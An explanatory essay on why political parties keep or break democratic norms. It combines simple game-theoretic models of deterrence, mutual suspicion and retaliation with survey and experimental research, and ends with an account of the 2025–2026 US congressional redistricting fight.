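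A party that breaks the norm passes both of its own projects and drops its rival's good one, which gives it a payoff of 1 and its rival a payoff of −1. Compared with restraint, the party gains 0.5 and its rival loses 1.5, because each project it adds or drops matters more to the rival. If the parties are equally likely to hold power in future, restraint is in a party's interest when its discount factor is at least 1/2.

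Now suppose that the executive can veto the legislature's bills, and that different parties control the two branches half the time. The veto makes restraint harder to sustain here. After a breach, a party out of power in the legislature can use its veto whenever it holds the executive, and in those periods the parties go back to passing only the two good projects. A breach therefore reduces payoffs in later periods by half as much as it would without a veto, and restraint now requires a discount factor of at least 2/3.

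This calculation assumes that the legislature has no urgent bill to which it can attach its demands. If it has one, it may be able to force its bad project past the veto. Fox and Polborn open with a 2013 example, in which congressional Republicans threatened not to raise the limit on government borrowing unless they got cuts to benefit programmes. They also find that a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single projects, supports restraint better than an all-or-nothing veto. It makes attaching demands to an urgent bill pointless, but it also prevents the parties from trading one good project for another, so both are worse off after a breach and have more reason to avoid one.

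Invernizzi and Ting (2023) reach a similar conclusion about checks and balances more generally in *Institutions and Political Restraint*. In their model, each election's winner can change an existing policy, but informal norms and formal barriers limit how far. Cooperation can be easier to sustain with fewer formal barriers, provided the norms are strict enough. This is a weak argument for removing checks, though, because in the veto example removing them helps restraint by making its collapse more frightening. A country that removed them and lost restraint anyway would be worse off than before.

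They also found, surprisingly, that more polarization makes restraint easier to uphold under the best available norms, although it lowers welfare. The simple game shows one way this could happen. If the parties move further apart, each may dread the other's turn in office more, and raising l from 2 to 4 at p = 0.5 lowers the required discount factor from 2/3 to 2/5. But polarization could also raise g, and Graham and Svolik found that voters with more extreme policy views were less willing to punish undemocratic candidates. Polarization may therefore make politicians more afraid of their rivals and less afraid of their own supporters. The American fights over judges took place as the parties grew more hostile, and their greater fear of each other did not preserve the old rules.

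### Unequal limits on retaliation

The law still limits what each party can do after restraint breaks down. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine argue that these limits also help determine whether restraint breaks down at all. A party thinking of tilting the rules must consider how far its rival could legally retaliate. Both parties can credibly threaten retaliation when the limits are roughly equal, but if the limits are sufficiently unequal, the favoured party has little reason to hold back.

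The same thing happens in the simple game if each party has its own gains and losses. Suppose parties A and B are equally likely to hold office, and A gains 1 by tilting. If B could retaliate by costing A 2, A would keep the rule with a discount factor of at least 2/3. If a court then limited B's retaliation so that A would lose only 1.2, A's average loss after a breach would fall to 0.1 per period, and A would need a discount factor of at least 10/11. If A would lose only 1, no discount factor would be enough. B may still want to keep the rule, but A can end it alone. Halving every gain and loss for both parties would not change the required discount factor. Tighter limits reduce the damage from a breach, but in this game they deter one only if they change the balance between the gain from tilting and the loss from retaliation.

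Helmke and colleagues argue that the US Constitution came to favour Republicans over Democrats in election law, though nobody wrote it to do so, as social groups sorted themselves into parties. States cannot pass laws that explicitly target people for their party affiliation, but they can draw districts that weaken the influence of urban voters, take the vote away from people with felony convictions, and require identification at the polls, which Helmke and colleagues say falls hardest on minorities and poorer voters. Most of the groups affected lean Democratic. In the University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Kroeger says that Republicans would see less to gain from these tactics if race and party were not so closely linked. The advantage could therefore shrink if voters changed parties, even if the law stayed the same.

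To support the argument, Helmke and colleagues combined and extended data on the American states. They show that the parties' legal opportunities to tilt elections became more unequal and that the parties' behaviour diverged. Helmke and Paine (2022) describe some of the history in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*. From the 1970s to the 2000s, most congressional maps gave neither party much of an advantage, and both parties tended to make voting easier, for instance by letting people register at motor vehicle offices. After the 2010 census, Republican legislatures drew maps that strongly favoured their party and passed more laws requiring photo identification. Democrats had trouble drawing similarly favourable maps because city voters are easy to pack into a few overwhelmingly Democratic districts but hard to spread across many districts that Democrats would win narrowly.

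The timing fits the theory, but other causes could have produced the same pattern, and Helmke and colleagues do not claim to have ruled them out. For example, Republican legislators may have come under more pressure from their voters to pass such laws. A better test would be whether Republicans held back once Democrats had found a way to retaliate, and the redistricting fight of 2025 and 2026 comes closer to that.

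The theory explains the judicial filibuster less well. The legal limits were equal, since either party could abolish it by a simple-majority vote, yet restraint collapsed. Democrats also moved first, in 2013, although Helmke and Paine describe the Senate as biased towards Republicans. One possible explanation is that judgeships resemble the last row of the table, since only one party can fill each seat. Another is that Democrats thought Republicans had already ended restraint by blocking so many nominees, in which case there was little left to protect.

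### Discipline inside a party

In the models so far, each party is a single player. Goldstein and Schumock (2024), in *The Weight of Precedent*, separate a political executive, such as a president, from the party behind her. If she tries to break a norm, the party can go along or try to stop her, though it may fail. If the party stops her, it also withholds cooperation for a number of periods, perhaps by raising less money for her or doing less to pass her programme. This hurts the party too. If she breaks the norm, she and the party both get a one-time benefit but permanently lose what they gained by working together under it.

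One of their illustrations shows how much patience this requires. Each player gets 1.5 per period from cooperating under the norm and 1 from going separate ways. A player who breaks the norm gets a one-time benefit of 1.5. Discipline works one time in three, and the punishment lasts three periods. An executive whose party will not stop her keeps the norm only if her discount factor is above 2/3. If she expects discipline, a discount factor of about 0.52 is enough. But the party will discipline her only if its own discount factor is at least about 0.82.

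Goldstein and Schumock think parties are often more patient than their leaders, because parties can outlive them and ambitious members may want to hold the office themselves. The party also has to choose a punishment that it would carry out. The punishment must last long enough to deter the executive, but not so long that it harms the party more than the norm benefits it.

They then add a second party. If its executive would respect the norm, each party has more reason to discipline its own leader. If the rival would break the norm as soon as it took office, a party has less to preserve by disciplining its leader, and in one of their examples the threat of discipline stops working altogether.

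Goldstein and Schumock also find that parties are more likely to break norms when their hold on office is weak. The reverse is true in the simple game, where the rule protects whoever is out of office, so a party that expects to stay in office has the least reason for restraint. In Goldstein and Schumock's model, a party out of office gets nothing with or without the norm, and the norm makes office more valuable. A party that expects to keep winning therefore has more to lose by destroying it. Fair treatment of the opposition is closer to the rule in the simple game. The custom of presidents sharing information with Congress may be closer to the norm in Goldstein and Schumock's model, since it can help a governing party make better policy.

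The model's main historical case is the tradition that presidents serve no more than two terms, which lasted from George Washington's retirement until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940. Republicans passed over Ulysses Grant when his supporters sought a third term for him in 1880. In 1912 Theodore Roosevelt failed to win the Republican nomination, ran for another party and split the Republican vote. Democrats backed Franklin Roosevelt in 1940, while the economy was still recovering from the Depression and Europe was at war. In the model's terms, the crisis raised the benefit of breaking the norm, and his party chose not to stop him. The Twenty-second Amendment made the limit law in 1951.

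The story is plausible, but it is a weak test because Republicans already had a sitting president, William Howard Taft, in 1912 and might have rejected Roosevelt even if there had been no tradition to defend. Goldstein and Schumock also acknowledge that an observer may be unable to tell a leader who keeps a norm willingly from one who keeps it because she fears her party.

### When a politician's interests differ from the party's

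A party may survive for a century, but its legislators have shorter careers. Suppose a party has a discount factor of 0.9 and one of its legislators has a 70 per cent chance of still being in office next period. If she cares only about her time in office, her own discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. With g = 1, l = 2 and p = 0.5, she would gain by breaking the rule even though her party would gain by keeping it.

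Primaries and donors can widen this gap, as Republicans' response to the 2020 election shows. In January 2021, 139 House Republicans voted against accepting valid electoral votes for Joe Biden. Newer members objected at a higher rate, according to an article quoted by Election Law Blog. They may have felt more vulnerable to a challenge from within their party. The higher rate doesn't show that short careers made them reckless, because they may have had more years in politics ahead of them than longer-serving colleagues.

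Members had good reason to worry about such challenges. Axios reported in *Impeachment Republicans dwindle* (2022) that Tom Rice of South Carolina, who had voted to impeach Trump, lost his primary by more than 25 points. Four other Republicans who had voted for impeachment were retiring, although redistricting had also made re-election harder for some of them. Bartels and Carnes found in *House Republicans were rewarded for supporting Donald Trump's 'stop the steal' efforts* (2023) that Trump's supporters in the House were less likely to lose primaries or retire, and more likely to run for higher office. The rewards included campaign money, according to *They legitimized the myth of a stolen election and reaped the rewards* (2022).

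Denying the 2020 result may have hurt the Republican Party as a whole. Malzahn and Hall (2023), in *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms*, found that statewide candidates who denied the result did about 2.3 percentage points worse than other Republicans in general elections, after allowing for each state's partisanship. In primaries they did roughly 2 points better, though Good Authority notes that this estimate is uncertain. If both figures are right, denying the result could improve a candidate's chance of winning the nomination while making the party more likely to lose the seat.

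House members can often ignore that second risk. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) estimates that redistricting after the 2020 census left only 34 of the 435 House districts with an expected margin below five points. A member from one of the other districts may lose influence if her party loses the House, but she will probably keep her seat as long as she wins her primary.

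Parties' most active supporters may not take a longer view either. *Political parties and loser's consent in American politics* uses recent surveys to show that party activists are no more committed than ordinary citizens to democratic norms, especially the norm that losers accept defeat. It also argues that changes in campaign finance and the media have weakened the parties' own commitment. This is a problem for any theory in which parties protect a norm because they take a longer view than individual politicians.

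Some evidence contradicts the idea that elections make politicians short-sighted. For *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada over three years. The politicians chose between quick repairs that would keep a bridge open for ten years and a new bridge that would last at least sixty but take five years to build. Those whose next election was closer were no more likely to choose the quick repairs. Those who believed that voters think about the long term were more willing to choose the new bridge. Replacing a bridge is very different from giving up power to a rival, so the study cannot show how patient politicians would be about rules. It does suggest that an approaching election alone is not enough to infer a low discount factor.

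Politicians may also be less calculating than the models assume. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more prone than other people to stick with a losing course because of what they had already invested in it. They also more strongly preferred whichever policy was presented as the status quo. Such habits could help an old norm survive after it had stopped serving either party, but they could also prolong a fight that both would gain from ending.

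A divided party also struggles to make the threats and promises on which deterrence depends. *We're Ungovernable* (Green 2024) traces a long decline in House Republicans' ability to act together, which culminated in repeated struggles to choose a Speaker and pass major bills in the Congress of 2023 to 2025. Leaders in that position could hardly promise a rival that all their members would honour a deal. But disunity can protect a rule when breaking it takes a majority vote, as it did with the filibuster in 2022 and 2026. If a president can break a rule on his own, a few dissenters in his party cannot stop him just by withholding their votes.

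## What happens when each side expects the other to cheat?

A party can want to keep a rule and still break it because it expects the other side to. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't capture this, since each side there does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best but does worst if it alone is restrained, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the Republicans' payoff first.

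| | Democrats keep the rule | Democrats break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Republicans keep the rule** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Republicans break the rule** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Republicans think that Democrats will keep the rule with probability q. Keeping it too is worth 4q to them, because they get 4 if Democrats keep it and 0 if they don't. Breaking it is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Republicans therefore do better by keeping the rule only if:

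4q ≥ 2 + q, which means q ≥ 2/3

A Republican leader who sees a 60 per cent chance that Democrats will keep the rule expects a payoff of 2.4 from keeping it and 2.6 from breaking it. He will therefore break it, even though he would rather that everyone kept it. To keep the rule, he has to think Democrats are at least twice as likely to keep it as to break it, because keeping it when they break it leaves him 2 worse off, while breaking it when they keep it leaves him only 1 worse off. If being the only one to keep the rule were worth −2 instead of 0, he would need to be 80 per cent sure that Democrats would keep it.

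Mutual suspicion alone can therefore lead both parties to cheat. Suppose both have the payoffs in the table, but each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is an opportunist who will break the rule whatever happens. Each then puts the chance that the other will keep the rule at no more than 60 per cent, so both break it. By Bayes' rule, neither should become more suspicious, because a rival acting out of fear would have broken the rule just as surely as an opportunist. Real politicians are more likely to take the breach as proof that their rival is an opportunist.

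Reassuring one party may not prevent this. Democrats who completely trusted Republicans' aims would still break the rule if they knew Republicans distrusted them. Each party has to trust the other and believe that the other trusts it. Patient parties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have a similar problem, because they benefit from restraint only while they expect their rival to show it too.

### Retaliation by mistake

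Parties that meet repeatedly can at least respond to what their rival has done. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the simplest way to do this famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

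Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose both parties play it, and in the first round Republicans misread a harmless Democratic law as an attempt to tilt elections.

| Round | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the rule | Keep the rule, but Republicans see a breach |
| 2 | Break it in retaliation | Keep it |
| 3 | Keep it | Break it in retaliation |
| 4 | Break it in retaliation | Keep it |

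The feud continues like this until someone makes another mistake. With the assurance game's payoffs, each party alternates between 3 and 0 and averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get if both always broke the rule. A second misreading can make both parties break the rule in the same round, and each then has a real breach to answer in every round. If parties overlook breaches as often as they imagine them, some feuds end by luck, but in the long run both parties keep the rule in only a quarter of the rounds, however rare the mistakes are. If they sometimes imagine breaches but never overlook them, both end up breaking the rule for good.

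A generous version of tit-for-tat can end a feud by sometimes letting a breach go unanswered. If both parties forgive one breach in three, a single misreading leads to two retaliations on average before the feud ends. But forgiving lowers a party's payoff when its rival is an opportunist. Against a rival that always breaks the rule, a party that forgives a third of the time gets an average payoff of about 1.3 per round, compared with 2 if it never forgave.

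In 1995 Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod compared several remedies for accidental breaches. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes, but contrition did even better against players who had. A contrite player who breaks the rule by accident accepts the punishment without hitting back, which ends the feud quickly without inviting exploitation. But contrition helps only when the offender knows it has offended. A party accused over a law it considers harmless sees nothing to be contrite about, and will regard the retaliation as the first breach.

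In political feuds, each side can often blame the other for starting it. In the fight over judges, Republicans could date the first breach to the Democratic filibusters of 2003, and Democrats to the Republican ones under Obama. Voters may not be much help in settling such arguments. In a Canadian experiment reported in *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens' Perspectives*, reminding people of their own party's undemocratic conduct during the 2022 trucker convoy did not change how democratic they thought the party was. A similar reminder about a rival party lowered their opinion of that party if they had strong views about the convoy, although this result came from an exploratory analysis, not the planned test. Someone who judges parties this way will notice the other side's retaliation and overlook what their own side did to provoke it.

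### How much cheating do partisans expect?

Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, asked whether American voters are caught in such a trap, which they called the subversion dilemma. *Toward building deliberative digital media* explains that the name comes from the security dilemma in international relations, in which one country arms itself out of fear, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and a war can follow that neither wanted. In a Springer Nature post about the research, Braley's team compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the assurance game fits their argument better because they assume that both sides want democracy and would undermine it only out of fear.

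Braley and colleagues began with an observational study in which they asked 1,973 partisans about acts such as ignoring rulings by the other party's judges, closing polling stations in towns that support it, and using violence to block its laws. Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated the other side's willingness to do such things. The more willing people believed their opponents were to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. This held after the researchers accounted for how strongly people identified with their party, how extreme their policy views were, and how much they disliked the other side.

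The correlation does not show that fear of the other side's cheating makes people willing to cheat. Someone already willing to close the other side's polling stations may assume that everyone else is like that. Braley and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants. They asked partisans seven questions about how willing the other side's supporters were to break democratic norms. After each answer, they told the treatment group what those supporters had actually said in a survey, while the control group got no feedback. The treatment group became less willing to break democratic norms or vote for candidates who did, and felt warmer towards the other party.

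The effect was moderate. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the experiment in Germany, where average willingness to break norms fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which they describe as 8 per cent larger than the original, so the American effect was about 0.37. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that roughly 64 per cent of the people who saw the true figures were less willing to break norms than the average person who did not.

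The German result matters because Germany has many parties, so voters have no single opponent to fear. But there is still another worry about the design, because people who have just read that most of their opponents reject election-rigging may take this as a hint about which answer is respectable, and give that answer without becoming any less afraid.

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) included the correction in a much larger test, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They chose the 25 treatments from 252 submissions and tried them on 32,059 Americans. In the control group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Braley's correction lowered it by 5.76 points, more than any other treatment. The next most effective, a video about countries where democracy had collapsed, lowered it by 4.74.

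The megastudy also suggests that fear of the other side is distinct from dislike of it. Academics had predicted a correlation of 0.46 between a treatment's effect on animosity and its effect on support for undemocratic practices, but it was 0.25. Three treatments that made people like the other party more also made them slightly more supportive of undemocratic practices. One of these told people, truthfully, that their opponents would not accept disasters such as mass COVID deaths to win an election, so even reassuring people about the other side's ruthlessness doesn't necessarily make them more willing to keep the rules.

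Support for undemocratic practices also rose among people who read that their own party dominated American politics and would continue to do so for the foreseeable future. If fear were the only motive, this news should have lowered their support. The result is closer to what the repeated game predicts, since a party that expects to stay in office has little reason to fear retaliation. But it is weak evidence, because Voelkel and colleagues found that different groups accounted for the backfires of different treatments and doubted that the backfires had a single cause.

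### Legislators' guesses about voters

State legislators have more direct influence than voters over electoral maps and when ballots are counted. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 534 of them in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*. The legislators' own support for undemocratic practices averaged 11 out of 100, compared with 26 among the public. But they guessed that the average would be 48 among the other party's voters and 19 among their own party's, so they overestimated support among their opponents and underestimated it on their own side.

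Some legislators then saw the other party's true score before giving their own views. Their support for undemocratic practices averaged 7.76, which was 31 per cent lower than the 11.28 among those who had only guessed, though even that higher figure was low. Seeing the true score had no clear effect on support for political violence, which was already rare.

The sample is a serious limitation because fewer than one in twelve of the legislators contacted took part, and those most inclined to bend the rules may have been the least willing to discuss it with academics. A legislator deciding whether to redraw a map needs to know what the other party's legislators will do, but the researchers had data only on its voters, so the correction covered only them. Druckman and colleagues suspect that legislators' beliefs about the two groups are closely related. That is plausible, but it leaves open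 whether a rival legislator's voters can restrain him.

### Why the corrections may not work outside a survey

In politics, reassuring statistics about the other party get disputed. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) tested corrections under this condition. The correction had no effect on participants who also saw a challenge to its accuracy or a conflicting story about the other party. This weakens the case for relying on corrections, because a politician who gains from his supporters' fear has good reason to supply the conflicting story.

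Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, reached a similarly discouraging conclusion, based partly on repeated surveys of 9,810 Americans. One difficulty is that many people have no settled opinion to correct. The same person's estimate of how many opponents support undemocratic practices or violence often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next. If people partly make up their answers, a correction may change the answers without changing anything that guides their behaviour.

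The effects also fade. Two weeks after the megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 participants again. Effects on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to about 7 per cent of their original size. If that average applies to Braley's correction, less than half a point of its 5.76-point effect was left. Effects on support for undemocratic *candidates* were still at 42 per cent, which is more encouraging because ordinary people do vote for candidates. The effects of attempts to reduce animosity fade too. Bownds (2025), in *Why depolarization is hard*, quotes a review of 77 treatments whose average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale and decayed within two weeks.

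Some corrections last longer. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that credible facts about how elections work raised Republicans' confidence in elections, and that the effect was still there two weeks later, after the 2024 election. Even among highly engaged Republicans, the effects were large, at least 0.7 standard deviations. Corrections about election security may last longer than corrections about opponents' opinions because they give people a reason to think cheating would fail, whatever the other side wants. In the assurance game, such facts would reduce the harm a party expects if it keeps the rule and the other side cheats, so it could keep the rule with less trust.

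Evidence from other multiparty countries is weaker than Germany's. Bordeleau (2025), in *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices*, surveyed 3,033 people in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. They rated each party's commitment to democracy from 0 to 10, then said how far they agreed with twelve undemocratic statements on a five-point scale. In all three countries, people thought their own party more democratic than its rivals, but this opinion was almost unrelated to their support for undemocratic practices. In the United Kingdom, people who rated rival parties one point lower supported these practices 0.027 points more. In Australia, they supported them less by the same amount, and in Canada there was no clear relationship.

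Bordeleau suggests that the subversion dilemma may need two hostile parties, or rivals who are already visibly eroding democracy. Either could be right, but the German experiment worked in a multiparty system, and the studies also differ in what they measure. Most of the statements in Bordeleau's survey do not mention the other side. Someone who agrees that the government should be able to bend the law to solve pressing problems may just be impatient. Bordeleau also measured people's views of how democratic their rivals are, but had no independent figure to check those views against. His results are evidence that fear of opponents explains little of people's general tolerance for undemocratic government. They are weaker evidence that it explains little of people's willingness to act against opponents.

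### "They did it first"

Politicians may break a rule because they fear the other side will break it, or because the other side already has. They often cite an earlier breach to justify themselves.

Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, asked people in 15 Latin American countries whether politicians may act "at the margin of the law" if politicians on the other side do so. Agreement ranged from 28 per cent in Colombia to 60 per cent in El Salvador, and reached a majority in seven countries. People accepted this reason about as readily as the argument that politicians must sometimes bend the law to deliver on their promises. Support for the two differed clearly only in Panama.

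Lupu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,500 Americans in July 2023. Participants read about officials who broke democratic norms, and a random half also read that the other side had done something similar first. The researchers named no parties, so that participants would not recall a real provocation. The table shows the percentage who called each act at least somewhat justified or democratic.

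| Act | Justified, no provocation | Justified, other side went first | Democratic, no provocation | Democratic, other side went first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gerrymandering** (drawing districts to win more seats) | 24 | 37 | 29 | 36 |
| **Adding friendly judges to the courts** | 31 | 38 | 36 | 40 |
| **Ignoring court rulings** | 24 | 32 | 31 | 34 |

Most people still rejected gerrymandering after hearing that the other side had done it, but the share who accepted it rose by half. Banning the other side's extremists from holding rallies also became more acceptable, by about four points, when the other side had imposed a similar ban.

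In the scenario about court rulings, more participants excused the governor when he claimed that the other party had packed the courts with loyalists, even though they had only his word for it. A leader might therefore win some tolerance with an exaggerated or false accusation. Braley and colleagues similarly suggest that would-be autocrats may start a democracy's decline by accusing their opponents of subverting it. However, nobody contradicts the accuser in a survey, and Druckman's results suggest that contradiction matters a great deal.

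Lupu and colleagues found that independents are not a reliable check on such a cycle, even though they have no party to defend. Independents initially judged court-packing and bans on rallies more harshly than Democrats and Republicans did. When they heard that the other side had packed the courts first, the share who called court-packing justified and the share who called it democratic each rose by 13 percentage points. Partisans' views hardly changed, and the gap between the groups narrowed or disappeared. On gerrymandering, independents and partisans began with similar views and changed them by similar amounts.

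Partisans may have changed their judgments less because they had already assumed a provocation. Americans who follow politics closely have heard for years that the other side cheats, so they may see any breach as a response to an earlier one, even when the question mentions none.

The results were weaker where parties matter less. Lupu and colleagues ran similar experiments in Peru and Colombia, where only 9 and 13 per cent of people identify with a party. Colombians without a party became more accepting of court-packing when an earlier government had done it, but the effect in Peru was too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier bans on rallies made no clear difference in either country. "The other side" is hard to identify where parties are weak and short-lived, and people there may be less used to hearing politicians justify themselves this way. In the Latin American survey, partisans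 and non-partisans gave similar answers in ten of the fifteen countries. In Argentina and Uruguay, partisans were 13 to 14 points less willing than non-partisans to excuse retaliation.

A conditional principle can explain why independents respond to a provocation. Merits bias cannot easily do so, because independents have no party that would gain. Someone may think that gerrymandering is wrong but that nobody has to put up with it indefinitely. This explains why people call retaliation justified, but it is less clear why they call it more democratic. Some may think that a second gerrymander cancels the first and leaves voters fairly represented. Others may have only a vague idea of what democracy requires and conclude that anything both parties do must be normal. In that case, each round of retaliation would weaken the standard by which people judge the next.

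Voters who excuse retaliation make a party's threat to retaliate more believable, which should help deter a first breach. They also make it easier for a party to retaliate against a breach that never happened.

### When suspicion is accurate

A participant in one of Braley's studies complained to the university's ethics board that the researchers were spreading Republican propaganda, because they told people that ordinary Republicans are more committed to democratic norms than Democrats tend to think. The figures were accurate. But if some of the suspicion between the parties is justified, talking people out of it would leave them less prepared for what their opponents will do.

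The assurance game shows how such a mistake could harm a party. Suppose the true chance that the other party will keep a rule is 50 per cent, but after a correction a wary party believes it is 80 per cent. The wary party now keeps the rule, which is worth 2 on average, when breaking it would have been worth 2.5. If the true chance is 80 per cent, the same correction helps, because keeping the rule is worth 3.2 and breaking it only 2.8. Whether reassurance is good advice therefore depends on how the other party will behave, and surveys of its voters are an uncertain guide to that.

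*Uncommon and nonpartisan* finds that Americans of both parties overwhelmingly endorse democratic norms, and concludes that officials can undermine democracy without public support. The 139 House Republicans who voted against accepting valid electoral votes in January 2021 did not need most Republican voters to favour overturning elections in general. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek and colleagues, 2022) also finds that supporters of both parties value democracy highly, but that each side severely underestimates how much the other does.

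Voters also tolerate more from their own party than they endorse in principle. In the megastudy's control group, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 out of 100, but willingness to vote for a candidate of one's own party who had violated democratic principles averaged 52.5. A Democrat or Republican who learns only the lower figure will probably overestimate how much the other party's voters would restrain their leaders.

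Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, found a similar gap when she described real proposals for changing American election law that could allow a party to seize power later. People considered these preparatory steps much less threatening than power grabs, and comfortable majorities of both parties' voters backed them when their own side took them. Someone who tells a pollster he opposes overturning elections may therefore support a law that would make it possible, without noticing the connection.

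The Danish article *Udemokratisk adfærd fra den virkelige verden* ("Undemocratic behaviour from the real world") concludes that studies of hypothetical undemocratic acts have underestimated both how many people support real ones and how far researchers can reduce that support.

State legislators who put the other party's voters at 48 out of 100 were still wrong by more than 20 points, and a party that acts on such an error will break rules that its rival would have kept. It would be more honest to correct the error about voters and acknowledge that the correction leaves their leaders' intentions uncertain. Leaders could reduce that uncertainty by accepting limits that would hurt them if they planned to cheat, such as independent control of an election they expect to win.

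## What did the American redistricting fight of 2025 and 2026 show?

California had accepted a limit of this kind by letting an independent commission draw its congressional districts. In November 2025 its voters set the commission's map aside so that Democrats could answer a Republican gerrymander in Texas. Over the following year some politicians in each party redrew maps and others refused, while pollsters kept asking voters about redistricting.

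The party in charge of a state can gerrymander it by packing its opponents' voters into a few districts and spreading the rest thinly across the others. In an example from YouGov, three districts that are each 60 per cent Democratic become one that is 90 per cent Democratic and two that are 55 per cent Republican.

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. From 1970 until 2025, only two states redrew them between censuses for partisan advantage. Some states ban this, but federal law does not, and the Supreme Court has ruled that federal courts have no authority to stop partisan gerrymandering. Redrawing early is therefore a good example of constitutional hardball, the use of legal tactics that break established norms.

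### The sequence of moves

Republicans won the House by only 220 seats to 215 in 2024, and in the summer of 2025 Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps to give the party more seats. Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?* (2026) notes that redraws between censuses are most common when majorities are thin, which is when a few seats matter most. Texas went first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, threatened to retaliate, and Democratic legislators left Texas to delay the vote, but Governor Greg Abbott signed the new map on 29 August. In November, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved Newsom's response, Proposition 50.

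The table lists the new maps. Its targets come from Lieb (2026), *Republicans won the redistricting battle*, and its results from Oppenheim (2026), *Who won the redistricting war?*, which covers races projected by 5 November 2026.

| State | New map adopted | Party meant to gain | Seats targeted | Targeted seats gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas** | August 2025 | Republicans | 5 | 1 |
| **Missouri** | September 2025 | Republicans | 1 | Map not used |
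| **North Carolina** | October 2025 | Republicans | 1 | 0 |
| **Ohio** | October 2025 | Republicans | 2 | 0 |
| **California** | November 2025 | Democrats | 5 | 5 |
| **Utah** | November 2025 | Democrats | 1 | 1 |
| **Virginia** | April 2026 | Democrats | Up to 4 | Map not used |
| **Florida** | May 2026 | Republicans | 4 | 0, with one race undecided |
| **Tennessee** | May 2026 | Republicans | 1 | 1 |
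| **Louisiana** | May 2026 | Republicans | 1 | Undecided |
| **Alabama** | June 2026 | Republicans | 1 | 0 |

Not all of these were partisan attacks. Ohio's constitution required a new map, and a judge imposed Utah's after ruling that the legislature's map broke a state law against gerrymandering.

Courts decided much of the rest of the fight. A federal panel found that Texas had illegally sorted voters by race, but the Supreme Court let the state use its map. On 21 April 2026 Virginians narrowly approved a map that could have given Democrats four more seats. The next day, Axios judged in *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* (2026) that Republicans were favoured in fewer seats than they would have been without the fight. On 29 April the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* made it much harder to challenge maps under the Voting Rights Act, and four southern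 states adopted new maps within five weeks. On 8 May Virginia's Supreme Court threw out that state's map by four votes to three because legislators had begun the process too late. By early June, Lieb reported, Republicans stood to gain about ten seats overall.

Newsom's threat did not stop Texas. Republicans may have doubted that Californians would override their own commission. They may have believed the threat but expected to win a longer redistricting fight, since they controlled more of the states that could redraw. Or Trump may have cared so much about the 2026 election that no later loss would have deterred him. A more believable threat might have worked if Republicans doubted Newsom's, but not if Trump cared that much about 2026. Models of deterrence allow for all three explanations, and one case is not enough to tell which was right.

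The redistricting fight can't show that threats never work, because a successful threat prevents a redraw and so leaves no new map to count. When Indiana was considering a redraw, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said his state was watching what Indiana did. Indiana's Senate refused, and Illinois left its map alone. This outcome is consistent with deterrence, but Pritzker may have had little to threaten with, because Illinois's legislative leaders had doubted from the start that they could redraw.

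### What the election did to the maps

Democrats won at least 257 House seats in November 2026. When Oppenheim counted, they had held 11 of the 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn to capture. They had lost two, and two were undecided. They also won all six seats redrawn in their favour. Some Democrats called the Republican maps "dummymanders", gerrymanders that end up helping the other party.

The new maps are better judged against what would have happened under the old ones. By that standard, Republicans won several more seats than they otherwise would have, according to *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026). A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) found that only North Carolina's map had backfired, and only barely. There the Democrat Don Davis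 kept the seat that Republicans had redrawn to defeat him, and the Republican in the other redrawn district lost. Elsewhere the new maps helped Republicans or made no difference. A Democratic landslide hid the seats Republicans gained from the new maps.

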